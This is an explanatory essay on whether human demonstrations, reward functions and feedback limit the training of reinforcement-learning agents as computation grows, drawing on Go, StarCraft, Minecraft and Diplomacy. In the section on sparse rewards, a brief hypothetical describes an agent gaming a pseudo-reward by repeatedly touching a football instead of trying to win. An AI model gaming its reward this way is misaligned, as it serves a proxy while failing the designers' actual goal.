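# Whether human feedback or human demonstrations limit the training of AI agents at very large scale

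## How agents are trained and what people contribute

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by letting it act, scoring the outcome, and adjusting the program so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. Researchers have trained agents this way to play board games and video games and to control robots. More recently, they have trained large language models as agents that solve mathematical problems and write software. The trial and error runs on computers, but people have supplied much of what it depends on. They demonstrate the task, write the rule that scores the agent, or judge which of its attempts are better. If developers had far more computation than they have today, the need for these human contributions might limit agents, or agents might be able to do without most of them.

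### A five-cell world

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length overview of the field, gives an example small enough to work through by hand. An agent starts in one of the three middle cells of a five-cell column and moves up or down one cell at each step. The game ends when it reaches the top or bottom cell. The agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the bottom cell and 0 for every other move.

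That is already a complete reinforcement learning problem. The environment is the column and what each move does in it. The reward function is the rule that gives 1 at the bottom and 0 elsewhere. An episode is one run from the starting cell to either end. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing a move in each cell, which can be a fixed choice (always go down) or a set of probabilities (go down seven times in ten). Nobody could write out a rule for every situation in a video game or a programming task, so there the policy is a neural network that takes in the situation and outputs probabilities for the possible actions.

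The agent tries to collect as much reward as possible over the episode, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives $k$ steps later is multiplied by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, heading straight for the goal is worth 1 from the cell next to it, 0.9 from the middle cell and 0.81 from the cell above that. If $\gamma$ is 0, the agent considers only the reward from its next step, so it has a reason to prefer one direction only when it is beside the goal. If $\gamma$ is 1, a detour doesn't reduce the total, so up and down are equally good from the middle cell. Murphy leaves the choice of $\gamma$ to the designer, like the choice of the reward function, so even in this five-cell world a person decides what counts as success and how much delay matters.

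### Learning by trial

At the start of training, the policy may be no better than a coin flip. An agent that starts in the middle cell and moves by coin flip still reaches the bottom in half its episodes, which gives it plenty to learn from. The training program makes the moves in the successful episodes slightly more probable and the moves in the others slightly less probable, then runs more episodes with the changed policy. It repeats this for as long as the developer is willing to pay for it.

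*Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes group relative policy optimisation as the de facto standard for training language models on checkable problems. The model writes several answers to one problem, a program scores each answer, and the training step compares each score with the group's average. If two answers out of eight are right and score 1, while the other six score 0, the average is 0.25. Each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong answer is 0.25 below it, so the update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The published method also rescales these differences. If all eight answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, however much computation the attempts used.

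Researchers call this the problem of sparse reward. The agent almost always gets zero reward, so it has a signal to learn from only on the rare occasions when it happens to succeed. Random exploration works badly in such cases. If a door opens only after thirty correct left-or-right choices in a row, an agent choosing at random would open it about once in a billion attempts.

Exploration means trying actions that do not currently look best, to find out whether they lead somewhere better. A crude method is to have the agent act at random some fixed share of the time. A more refined one adds a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried in that situation. For language models, *Nudging Beyond the Comfort Zone* (2026) names exploration as a key bottleneck, because a policy can learn only from attempts it has already produced. A human demonstration can help a great deal when none of those attempts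 earn any reward. It can move the policy to a point where some attempts occasionally succeed, and trial and error can then take over.

Designers can also make the reward less sparse by hand. They add a pseudo-reward, which is an extra reward for something that should lead towards the goal. The agent may then learn to collect the pseudo-reward instead of pursuing the goal. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for touching the ball, which might learn to touch it, let go and touch it again instead of trying to win. One form of pseudo-reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer picks a function $\Phi$ that rates how promising each situation is, and adds $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for a move from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, so the agent loses by retreating from a promising situation what it gained by approaching it. But somebody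 still has to understand the task well enough to write $\Phi$.

In a competitive game, the agent also needs an opponent. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines self-play as an agent's interaction with copies or past versions of itself. The opponent improves as the agent does, without any need for human players, and the method has produced strategies beyond human expertise in Go, chess, poker and several video games. But self-play requires a great deal of computation and can settle on inferior strategies, partly because in some games, as in rock-paper-scissors, a new version can beat its predecessor and still lose to an older one. People must also define what counts as winning, although in Go the existing rules already do this.

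### Learning by copying

Imitation learning does without a reward. The learner receives demonstrations, which are records of what an expert saw and did, and trains to predict the expert's next action. The simplest version is behaviour cloning. It treats the matter as ordinary supervised learning, with the situation as the question and the expert's action as the right answer, and researchers were already using it to steer a vehicle in the late 1980s. (Another use of the same records, inverse reinforcement learning, is to work out what reward the expert seems to be pursuing and then train an agent on that.)

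A well-known weakness of cloning is that the expert's records cover only the situations that the expert got into. If a cloned driver steers slightly wrong, the car ends up slightly off centre, where the driver has few or no examples to follow, so its next error tends to be larger. The car can drift off the road even though each of the driver's predictions looked accurate in training.

Pre-training language models is by far the largest use of imitation learning. The model takes in a passage up to some point and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If the passage so far is the situation and the next token is the action, this is behaviour cloning of whoever wrote the passage. Pre-training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token the writer used, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that behaviour cloning with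 this penalty has exactly the same objective. Most of the people who wrote the text did not know they were demonstrating anything to a machine. Developers have so many of these demonstrations because people produced them as a by-product of writing for each other.

Researchers disagree about whether language models inherit the drifting driver's problem. Errors do build up in long outputs, and some researchers have suspected that this is a fundamental limit of next-token prediction. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* suggests the cause is instead ordinary error in fitting the model to its data. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) considers the harder case, where no setting of the model could reproduce the writer exactly. The build-up is then avoidable in principle, but efficient algorithms can only partly avoid it. The argument for a hard limit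 is therefore weaker than the driving example suggests, though such a limit remains possible.

After pre-training, developers usually have people write good responses to sample requests, then train the model to imitate these demonstrations too. Such demonstrations are much scarcer than pre-training text. Murphy calls it very difficult to collect enough of them, and gives this as a reason to move on to reinforcement learning. Checking an answer, or choosing the better of two, is often easier than writing a good one. Reinforcement learning can also let an agent do better than any example a person could have written.

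### The three kinds of human input

What people contribute to all this falls under three headings, and these differ a good deal in who does the work and how often.

| Input | What people produce | Who produces it | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Records of a person doing the task, such as game replays, driving logs, worked solutions or ordinary text | Players, drivers, paid writers, anyone who puts text online | Once for each domain; the records then serve any number of training runs |
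| Reward functions and checkers | A rule or program that turns a result into a number | Researchers and engineers | Once for each task |
| Judgements | Verdicts on the agent's own attempts, usually which of two is better | Paid raters, specialists, sometimes users | Continually, as the agent changes |

A single system can use several of these. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), an agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, started by imitating human replays and then learned from games against other versions of itself.

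"Once for each task" covers very different amounts of work. One rule for who has won serves every game of Go, while each mathematics problem needs its own known answer and each programming exercise needs its own tests. A reward that a program computes by checking the result in this way is called a verifiable reward. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented recipe for training language models after pre-training, in which a checking function gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. A finished checker can score any number of attempts with no further human effort, but someone must be able to write a reliable one. *From Exploration to Exploitation* (2025) notes that the method works only where dependable checks and good annotations exist. A unit test can establish that a function sorts a list correctly, but it is much less clear what program could establish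 that an essay is good.

For tasks such as essay writing, developers rely on human judgements. An agent in training needs far more scores than people could give, so developers train a network called a reward model to predict human judgements from a sample of them. The reward model then scores the agent's attempts in place of the raters. In the usual design, it gives each attempt a number, and the difference between two numbers determines the predicted chance that a rater would prefer one attempt to the other. If the numbers are equal, each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of being preferred; if they differ by one, the higher-scoring attempt has a chance of about 73 per cent.

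Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list as one advantage of this approach that judgements can be easier to give than demonstrations. They also note that developers in practice repeat the cycle of collecting judgements, fitting the reward model and training the agent. Repetition makes sense because a changed agent will do things that earlier raters never saw. Each repetition also requires more human time, unlike reusing a finished checker or a stored replay.

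### Which input runs short?

Developers have recently put much more of their computation into training on verifiable rewards. In passages quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, described this training as the major new stage added to the making of language models in 2025. He attributed most of that year's gains in capability to longer reinforcement learning runs on models of roughly unchanged size, using computation that laboratories had originally meant for pre-training. This is one well-placed observer's judgment rather than a measurement, but if it is right, the most important input in 2025 was already shifting from text written by people to problems that programs can check.

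Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect the shift to go much further. They foresee agents that learn mainly from their own experience and reach superhuman ability by doing so. According to TechTalks' *Are we at the cusp of a new era for artificial intelligence?* (2025), part of their case is that gains from supervised learning on human data alone are already slowing. The forecast comes from two prominent reinforcement learning researchers who have spent their careers on the method they recommend. An agent that learns from experience still needs something that separates success from failure, which people have so far mostly had to build or provide themselves.

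A developer with a larger budget can buy more chips and run more episodes. Demonstrations, checkers and judgements take people's time, and it is not obvious that their supply can grow nearly as fast, or that it needs to. If computation keeps getting more plentiful, will one of these inputs run short first?

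## What it means for human input to be the bottleneck

Human input is the bottleneck in training an agent if doubling the computation alone barely improves the agent, but doubling the human input as well would improve it a lot. If the agent would improve about as much either way, human input is not the bottleneck.

In symbols, let $P(C,H)$ be the performance an agent reaches with computation $C$ and human input $H$. Human input is the bottleneck when

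$$P(2C,H)-P(C,H)\;\ll\;P(2C,2H)-P(C,H).$$

Comparing the gains from more human input and more computation identifies the bottleneck only at one point in an agent's development, so the same agent could be short of chips one year and short of demonstrations the next. For human input to be the bottleneck, more of it must also be able to improve the agent. It would be odd to say that an agent that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly lacks human input, since neither more input nor more computation would improve its play. Human input and computation can also both be bottlenecks at once. If every hour of computation needs one label and the developer has exactly enough labels, doubling only the labels or only the computation achieves nothing.

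### Unlimited computation, a fixed amount of text

The human-input bottleneck is best measured in pre-training, because its demonstrations are easy to count. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) start from the premise that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computation spent on pre-training grows fourfold. If both rates held for five years, computation would grow about a thousandfold and text by 16 per cent.

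A common formula for a language model's loss (its penalty for poor predictions, so lower is better) shows what happens then. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) gives it as

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters in the model, $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and the other letters are constants that researchers fit to experiments. A developer with unlimited computation can make $N$ as large as it likes, which removes the middle term. If it has no more text, it still has $E + B/D^{\beta}$. No amount of text would remove $E$, since nobody can predict another person's next word perfectly. The last term is the part that comes from the shortage of data.

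The formula treats all training tokens as fresh. A developer that has run out of text can also repeat it, and Kim and colleagues tested how far that goes. They allowed their models only 200 million tokens of web text and put no limit on computation. The standard recipe soon stopped working. With too many repetitions or too many parameters, the models memorised the text, and one with 1.4 billion parameters predicted new text worse than one with 600 million. The researchers then made weight decay, which discourages memorising by pulling a network's weights towards zero, up to thirty times stronger than usual. Now the loss fell steadily as the models grew, roughly along the curve

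$$L = \frac{0.05}{N^{1.02}} + 3.43,$$

with $N$ in billions. On this curve, going from 300 million to 600 million parameters lowers the loss by about 0.09. Going from 1.4 billion to 2.8 billion lowers it by about 0.02, and all further growth put together could gain only about 0.02 more.

The limit of 3.43 was specific to that recipe. When Kim and colleagues trained several 300-million-parameter models separately on the same text and averaged their predictions, the estimated limit dropped to 3.34. Retuning the individual models lowered it to 3.27. They estimate that the standard recipe would need 5.17 times as much text to match their best combination, which used larger models and more of them. In a separate test on mathematical text, averaging the predictions of models trained on 4 billion tokens worked better than ordinary training on 73 billion.

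The main experiments used very little text by commercial standards, and the prediction that the savings persist with more text is an extrapolation. But the experiments do show that how much a developer needs more human data depends on how it uses the data it has, so any claim that human input is the bottleneck is about a particular way of training.

### A stop, a slowdown or a bill

People who call human input a bottleneck can mean different things. The strongest claim is that, with human input fixed, performance approaches a ceiling below the level that matters, no matter how much computation the developer uses. The 3.43 above is an estimate of such a ceiling, but only for one training recipe and one small body of text.

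A slowdown is a weaker claim than a hard stop. More computation still helps, but each doubling helps less than it used to, or each advance takes longer to arrive. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) argues that progress would slow in this way, but not stop, in a future where AI systems do most AI research. The difference matters a great deal for forecasting. If every advance takes 50% longer than expected, an otherwise correct forecast gets the dates wrong, but the advances it predicts still happen.

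Human input may also be merely a cost, as when an agent needs another thousand hours of labelling and the developer can hire people to do it. This would still count as a bottleneck under the inequality above, which compares outcomes with $H$ fixed. Whether it limits progress depends on how easily the developer can raise $H$ along with $C$. It is easy to hire more people to compare video clips, but it may be impossible at any price, at least for some years, to hire more people who can judge a proof at the edge of current mathematics.

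### Which human input grows with training

People do some of this work once, some for every task and some continually, so a simple way to write the total is

$$H_{\text{needed}} = a + bK + cN.$$

From here on, $N$ is the amount of experience the agent trains on, no longer the size of its network, and $K$ is the number of tasks. The fixed amount of human work for the whole project is $a$, such as one set of demonstrations to get the agent started. The human work for each task is $b$, such as writing its reward function, and the human work for each unit of experience is $c$, such as judging a fixed share of the agent's attempts.

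As an invented example, let $a$ be 100,000 hours, $b$ be 160 hours (about a month's work), and $c$ be one hour of human work per thousand hours of the agent's experience.

| Training | Fixed part, hours | Part for tasks, hours | Part for experience, hours | Total, hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 million hours of experience | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000 | 117,000 |
| 100 tasks, 1 billion hours | 100,000 | 16,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,116,000 |
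| 100,000 tasks, 1 billion hours | 100,000 | 16,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 17,100,000 |

The fixed part makes up 85 per cent of the human work in the small project and less than 1 per cent in the largest. Dividing the formula by $N$ shows why:

$$\frac{H_{\text{needed}}}{N} = \frac{a}{N} + \frac{bK}{N} + c.$$

As experience grows, $a/N$ shrinks towards zero, while $c$ stays constant. The middle term also shrinks towards zero if the number of tasks stays the same, but not if developers add tasks in step with experience. The fixed part can determine whether training can start, as demonstrations can when reward is sparse, but once people have supplied it, a longer training run doesn't need more. Only the work per task and the work per unit of experience can therefore become the limit as training grows.

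A developer can train a Go agent by self-play for a thousand times longer with no extra human work. Pre-training on fresh text is the opposite extreme, because every token is human work and $c$ is as high as it can be. Text is therefore an obvious thing to run short of, and the methods that Kim and colleagues tested are valuable because they get more training out of each token that a person wrote.

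The formula is crude because it treats $b$ and $c$ as constants, when both depend on the training method and on how good the agent has to be. $b$ falls if a model can write its own unit tests, and $c$ falls if a model can judge attempts in place of a person. Some of the work may also carry over, so the thousandth reward function takes less time than the first. The formula also treats hours as interchangeable, which they often aren't.

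### Quantity, quality and coverage

Forethought, crediting Herbie Bradley, divides data shortages into shortages of quantity, quality and coverage. In a shortage of quantity, the developer needs more of what it already has, such as encyclopaedia articles or programming exercises at the same level of difficulty. In a shortage of quality, the data covers the right skills but shows them done too poorly. Step-by-step solutions to hard mathematical problems, written by experts, would help, and so would filtering out the worst material. In a shortage of coverage, some knowledge or skill isn't in the data at all. For example, the developer may have thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of how anyone built one.

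A developer can have plenty of data and still be short of good data, as happened with StarCraft II. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (Mathieu, Ozair and colleagues, 2023) reports that about 20 million human games are publicly available. Nearly 5 million come from versions of the game that the researchers could use, and keeping only the top 22 per cent of players left 1.4 million. For AlphaStar itself, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*) trained an agent to imitate 971,000 replays chosen by the same standard of play. They then tuned it on just 16,000 winning games by much stronger players, which raised its win rate against the game's built-in Elite opponent from 87 to 96 per cent in one type of match.

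Mathieu and colleagues use "coverage" in a narrower, more technical sense than Forethought does, to mean how many of the possible pairs of situation and action appear in the data. A StarCraft II player has about $10^{26}$ possible actions at each step, compared with 18 in the Atari games that researchers often use for testing, so no archive of games could include more than a tiny fraction of the possible pairs. A neural network can partly make up for this by treating similar situations alike, but it can't do much with a skill that no example shows, which is the problem Forethought is concerned with.

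In the formula, coverage matters most when $K$ grows, since each new task may involve knowledge that nobody has recorded. Quantity matters most when $c$ is high. The formula doesn't account for quality, so an hour from a novice counts the same as an hour from an expert.

### OmegaStar

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, published a thought experiment about what developers could build with a trillion times more computation than they had in 2020 but only that year's ideas. Forecasters usually imagine an AI system and then ask how much computation it would require, whereas Kokotajlo started with a fixed amount of computation.

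He sketched five projects: a giant language model followed by an evolutionary search for good ways of combining many calls to it, a rerun of evolution in simulation, a huge engineering simulator, a simulated brain, and OmegaStar. OmegaStar matters most here because it is a reinforcement learning agent and builds on a system whose human inputs are well documented.

OmegaStar would be AlphaStar scaled up by seven orders of magnitude, from 139 million parameters to about 1.4 quadrillion. That is within the range that Kokotajlo associates with the number of connections in a human brain. It would train on all of the roughly 30,000 games then available on Steam, an online shop for computer games, instead of on one game. Training would take about $10^{34}$ floating-point operations (FLOP), such as additions or multiplications. That is some thirty billion times the computation used to train GPT-3,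 OpenAI's largest language model in 2020.

Kokotajlo expected such a system to be able to plan, understand its own strategic position, and automate a significant fraction of the economy, including much of AI research. He didn't say where the human games or the reward functions for 30,000 titles would come from. He later included a possible data limit among the unknown unknowns, a category he gave 5 per cent in total.

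A reviewer objected that the five examples give the amount of computation used but not the results, leaving the reader to assume that the results must be extraordinary. For the language model project, the reviewer asked whether 50,000 steps of evolutionary search would be enough, and enough for what. One could ask the same about OmegaStar's 30,000 games. Kokotajlo agreed that he had mostly not written out the case for the designs and said he would welcome a post explaining why none of them would work.

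He also indicated how the missing argument might go: AlphaStar is superhuman at StarCraft, so OmegaStar should be superhuman at all games. The premise is a little too strong, because Vinyals and colleagues report that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players, which doesn't make it better than the best of them. The larger problem is generalising from one game to all games. StarCraft II had a huge archive of human play and a rule by which a program can tell who has won. If the other 30,000 games lack one or the other, success at StarCraft is weak evidence about them.

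When another commenter asked how OmegaStar could transform the economy, Kokotajlo suggested asking which skills a transformative system needs, whether training encourages them, whether the network is big enough to learn them, and whether it trains for long enough. More computation can provide a bigger network and longer training. Whether training encourages the right skills depends on the tasks and rewards, and people had supplied both for AlphaStar.

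The philosopher Joe Carlsmith was more doubtful than Kokotajlo. In their exchange, he gave a millionfold increase in computation about a 25 per cent chance of being enough for an advanced, planning, strategically aware system, and a trillionfold increase a 65 per cent chance. This leaves a 35 per cent chance that even a trillionfold increase would fall short. A shortage of human input is one possible reason, and its size can be roughly estimated.

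### Counting the hours

The estimates below start from AlphaStar's records for each of the three kinds of human input. They assume that a person works 2,000 hours a year and that every game on Steam would need as much human input as StarCraft II, which is surely wrong for many of them.

**Demonstrations.** If AlphaStar's 971,000 replays average ten minutes each, they contain about 160,000 hours of play. That length is close to the 11-minute average in the larger collection that Mathieu and colleagues describe, which totals more than 30 years of play. The same amount for each of 30,000 different games would be about 5 billion hours. Each StarCraft replay records two people, so the time they spent playing is twice the recorded time.

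This estimate assumes that OmegaStar would need a full set of replays for each game, whereas AlphaStar needed only one set. A single network that learned thousands of games would probably apply some of what it learned in one game to others, and if each game needed only 1 per cent as many replays, the total would fall to 50 million hours. The total could also be higher, because many games take far longer than ten minutes. People play games for fun, so a developer wouldn't necessarily have to pay for the hours, but it would have to get recordings of them. Most games don't have a publisher that has released millions of recordings, and for most games they may not exist.

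If an engineer needs a month to write and test a reward function for one game, 30,000 games need 2,500 person-years, or two and a half years of work for a thousand engineers. At \$200,000 per engineer per year, this would cost \$500 million. That is expensive, but it would not prevent a developer who can afford $10^{34}$ FLOP from doing it.

The total depends heavily on the assumption that each game takes a month of human work. A day might be enough for a game that displays a score or declares a winner, and at 240 working days a year the total would be 125 person-years. A game about open-ended building could take much longer than a month, because somebody would first have to decide what counts as playing it well. In either case, the total doesn't depend on how long the agent trains on each game.

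AlphaStar's main reward came from winning and losing, and no one had to judge its play during training. If people had needed to judge it, they would have had about 1,100 years of play to judge for each of the twelve agents trained, compared with 18 years in the human replays. Vinyals and colleagues report that each agent's training program processed about 50,000 steps a second and used each piece of experience twice, so about 25,000 steps a second were new. Over 44 days, that makes roughly $10^{11}$ new steps per agent, each covering an average of 370 milliseconds of play.

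In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on simple Atari games and simulated robots. Raters compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on the average comparison. They gave feedback on less than 1 per cent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and a reward model supplied the rest. If people labelled 1 per cent of the new steps and spent five seconds on each, the upper end of both figures, one AlphaStar agent would need about 1.3 million hours of labelling, or about 660 person-years. Training on 30,000 games, with the same amount of experience in each, would need about 20 million person-years.

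Five seconds per step is too pessimistic, since a rater who compares two clips judges several steps at once. At AlphaStar's pace, a pair of two-second clips contains about eleven steps, which would cut the total to roughly 2 million person-years. The assumption of 1 per cent matters far more, because it means that an agent that trains ten times longer needs ten times as many labels. Christiano and colleagues used between 30 minutes and five hours of human time for each task. If five hours per game were enough for every game on Steam, the labelling would take 75 person-years in total. StarCraft is much harder than their tasks, so five hours is not a sensible forecast for it. But the estimate of 20 million person-years is higher than 75 almost entirely because it assumes that the number of labels a reward model needs rises with the agent's experience, rather than staying roughly fixed for each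 task.

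## When agents can do without human demonstrations

The estimate for OmegaStar included about 5 billion hours of recorded human play, on the assumption that every game needs demonstrations. If an agent can learn a game without them, the developer needs no recorded play for that game but needs more computation. Go is the best example of this tradeoff because DeepMind trained closely related programs with and without human games.

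### Go

AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, began by imitating people. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) describe training a slightly earlier version. They trained a policy network to predict strong players' next moves, using 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on an online server. After about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs), it predicted 57 per cent of moves correctly in positions it hadn't seen. Another day of reinforcement learning by self-play, on the same number of GPUs, produced a policy that beat the original network in more than 80 per cent of their games.

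AlphaGo also needed a value network, which estimates from a position who will win, and there were too few human games to train it well. The archive held 29.4 million moves but only 160,000 results, and successive positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result. A value network trained on the archive memorised the results. Its error was 0.19 on games it had seen and 0.37 on new ones. The researchers then had AlphaGo's policy play more than 30 million games against itself and trained the value network on one position from each. The error on new positions fell to 0.234, close to the 0.226 on the training positions.

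AlphaGo Zero used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, started from a network with random weights. In each position, the program ran 1,600 simulated continuations, using the network's current guesses to decide which moves to explore. The moves that this search visited most were usually stronger than those the network would have chosen alone. The program played one of them, carried on to the end of the game, and then trained the network to reduce

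$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

Here $z$ is the result of the game and $v$ is the network's prediction of it. The vector $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ gives the search's probability for each move, and $\mathbf{p}$ gives the network's. The last term applies weight decay. The middle term is the penalty used in behaviour cloning, with the search as the demonstrator. AlphaGo Zero therefore learned by copying at every move, but it copied an improved version of itself, and each improvement to the network made the next search stronger.

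After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100–0. By then it had played 4.9 million games against itself, about thirty times the number of human games the earlier version had learned from.

The researchers also trained the same network purely to imitate human games. It was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours on DeepMind's hardware. This comparison doesn't show how the imitator would have done if it had gone on to self-play. AlphaGo Master is a closer test, because it started from human games and then used the same reinforcement learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. The match shows that a program could reach Master's level without human games. It can't establish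 that those games held Master back, because Master also relied on hand-designed features and, by outside estimates, AlphaGo Zero used about twice as much training computation.

Replacing the head start would have taken a great deal of computation. At about 150 moves a game, AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million games required roughly a trillion simulations. According to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, training computation grew by a factor of 300,000 between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. By later estimates, no published system used more than AlphaGo Zero until 2021. Eric Jang's *Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026) reports that KataGo, an open-source program released by David Wu, has since cut the computation needed to learn strong Go from scratch by a factor of 40.

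Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, explain that they did the work because human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems. Go was not really one of these problems, since its game records were plentiful and good. DeepMind withheld the records it already had to find out whether the method would work without them.

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, then applied nearly the same method to three games, with almost no tuning for each. Their program, AlphaZero, overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training and the shogi program Elmo after less than two. But 5,000 of Google's specialised chips were generating games in parallel, so a single chip would have needed more than two years to generate four hours' worth of games.

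| Program | Human games | Self-play games | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, 2015 version | 160,000 | Over 30 million | About 4 weeks for the main networks | Beat the European champion 5–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, short run | None | 4.9 million | 3 days | Beat the 2016 AlphaGo 100–0 |
| AlphaGo Zero, long run | None | 29 million | 40 days | Beat AlphaGo Master 89–11 |
| AlphaZero, Go | None | 21 million | 34 hours | Beat the short-run AlphaGo Zero 60–40 |
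| AlphaZero, chess | None | 44 million | 9 hours | Unbeaten in 100 games against Stockfish |

The training times aren't comparable as amounts of computation, since the hardware differed.

People still supplied some information about each game. Silver and colleagues list the exact rules, a way of encoding the board and the moves, a maximum game length, and the typical number of legal moves. This takes little work per game, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each one, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. AlphaZero is good evidence that one method can learn many games without demonstrations, but much weaker evidence that a single agent could learn all of them at once, as OmegaStar would have to.

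### Minecraft

In Minecraft, a building and survival game, a player must collect wood, make tools, mine stone and iron, and dig deep underground to get a diamond. A beginner pressing random keys will sometimes get wood from a tree but will almost never find a diamond.

OpenAI trained an agent on videos of people playing. Online videos show the screen but not which keys the player pressed, so they aren't complete demonstrations. For *Video PreTraining*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded their keys and mouse. They used these recordings to train a network to infer the player's action between two moments of video. This is easier than choosing an action, because the network is also given the video that follows. The network then labelled about 70,000 hours of online video, and they trained a policy network to imitate the labelled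 play. Each hour that OpenAI paid for made about 35 hours of free video usable.

The imitator could chop down trees and make simple tools. After further training by reinforcement learning, it made a diamond pickaxe, which takes skilled players more than twenty minutes, in 2.5 per cent of ten-minute episodes. An agent trained with the same reinforcement learning from random weights earned almost no reward.

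DreamerV3 weakened that case for demonstrations by collecting diamonds without any. In *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023) had the agent learn a model that predicts the results of its actions, then trained the policy largely on sequences the model generated. In the later published version, the agents found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of play at the game's normal speed, compared with about eight years of play by OpenAI's contractors and video makers.

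The two tasks differed somewhat. OpenAI's agent used a mouse and keyboard as a person does, and it had to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes three diamonds. DreamerV3 needed only one diamond, had simplified crafting commands and broke blocks faster than normal. It also received a reward for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond, and OpenAI's agent had similar rewards. People who knew the game had therefore, in effect, told DreamerV3 what to collect and in what order. DreamerV3 replaced thousands of hours of demonstrations with a better learning algorithm and a list of milestones that an experienced player could write in a few minutes.

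### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players try to conquer Europe by making and breaking alliances. Agents trained with computation alone have had more trouble with it than with Go, and the difficulty of finding the reward explains little of the difference.

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an ideal strategy does not depend on who the opponent is, and it can't lose on average even to someone who plays in an unfamiliar style. With more players, or when cooperation helps, there can be several good strategies that don't work together. For example, driving on the left works if everyone does it, and so does driving on the right. An agent that has only driven among copies of itself may have learned either.

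In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained agents by self-play on Diplomacy without negotiation. On a two-player map, their agent became superhuman. On the full seven-player map, self-play produced an agent that played in a way incompatible with agents trained on human games. Those agents stood in for human players, so the result is indirect evidence about people, but the contrast between the two maps is hard to explain except by different conventions of play.

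A later agent, Diplodocus, kept some human data and used it as an anchor. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, first trained a policy $\tau$ to imitate people. The agent then looked for a policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[u(a)] - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\tau),$$

where $u(a)$ is the expected score from action $a$, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ departs from human play, and $\lambda$ sets the price of departing. The best policy gives each action a probability proportional to $\tau(a)e^{u(a)/\lambda}$. Suppose people choose move A 80 per cent of the time and move B 20 per cent, and B is worth one point more. With $\lambda = 1$, the agent plays B about 40 per cent of the time. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it plays B almost always. It improves on human play where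 there is a lot to gain and otherwise stays close to what its partners expect.

In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of Diplodocus had higher average scores than everyone else who played more than two games. Meta's Cicero, which negotiated in English as well as choosing moves, learned from about 125,000 human games, about 40,000 of which included messages. Over 40 games in an online league, it ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than once. More self-play wouldn't obviously have replaced the human games, because the rules of Diplomacy don't determine what an English sentence means to the person reading it.

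### When demonstrations are dispensable

Go, Minecraft and Diplomacy suggest four conditions under which a developer can leave demonstrations out.

To learn without human demonstrations, an agent needs a simulator that takes little compute to run. AlphaZero played about 1,400 games of chess a second during training, and it could use the rules to look ahead before choosing a move. DreamerV3 had to learn its own model for looking ahead, but it still needed a game that could run for months without damaging anything.

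The task must also have a clear score, which in Go follows from the rules, and an untrained agent must sometimes earn it. Self-play helps greatly with the second condition, because when two equally bad players meet, one of them still wins. A Go program playing itself wins about half its games throughout training, so it never faces the long stretch of zeros that keeps an agent acting at random in Minecraft from learning.

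Finally, success must not depend on matching what people do. Go meets this condition because a move can win the game even if no human would understand it.

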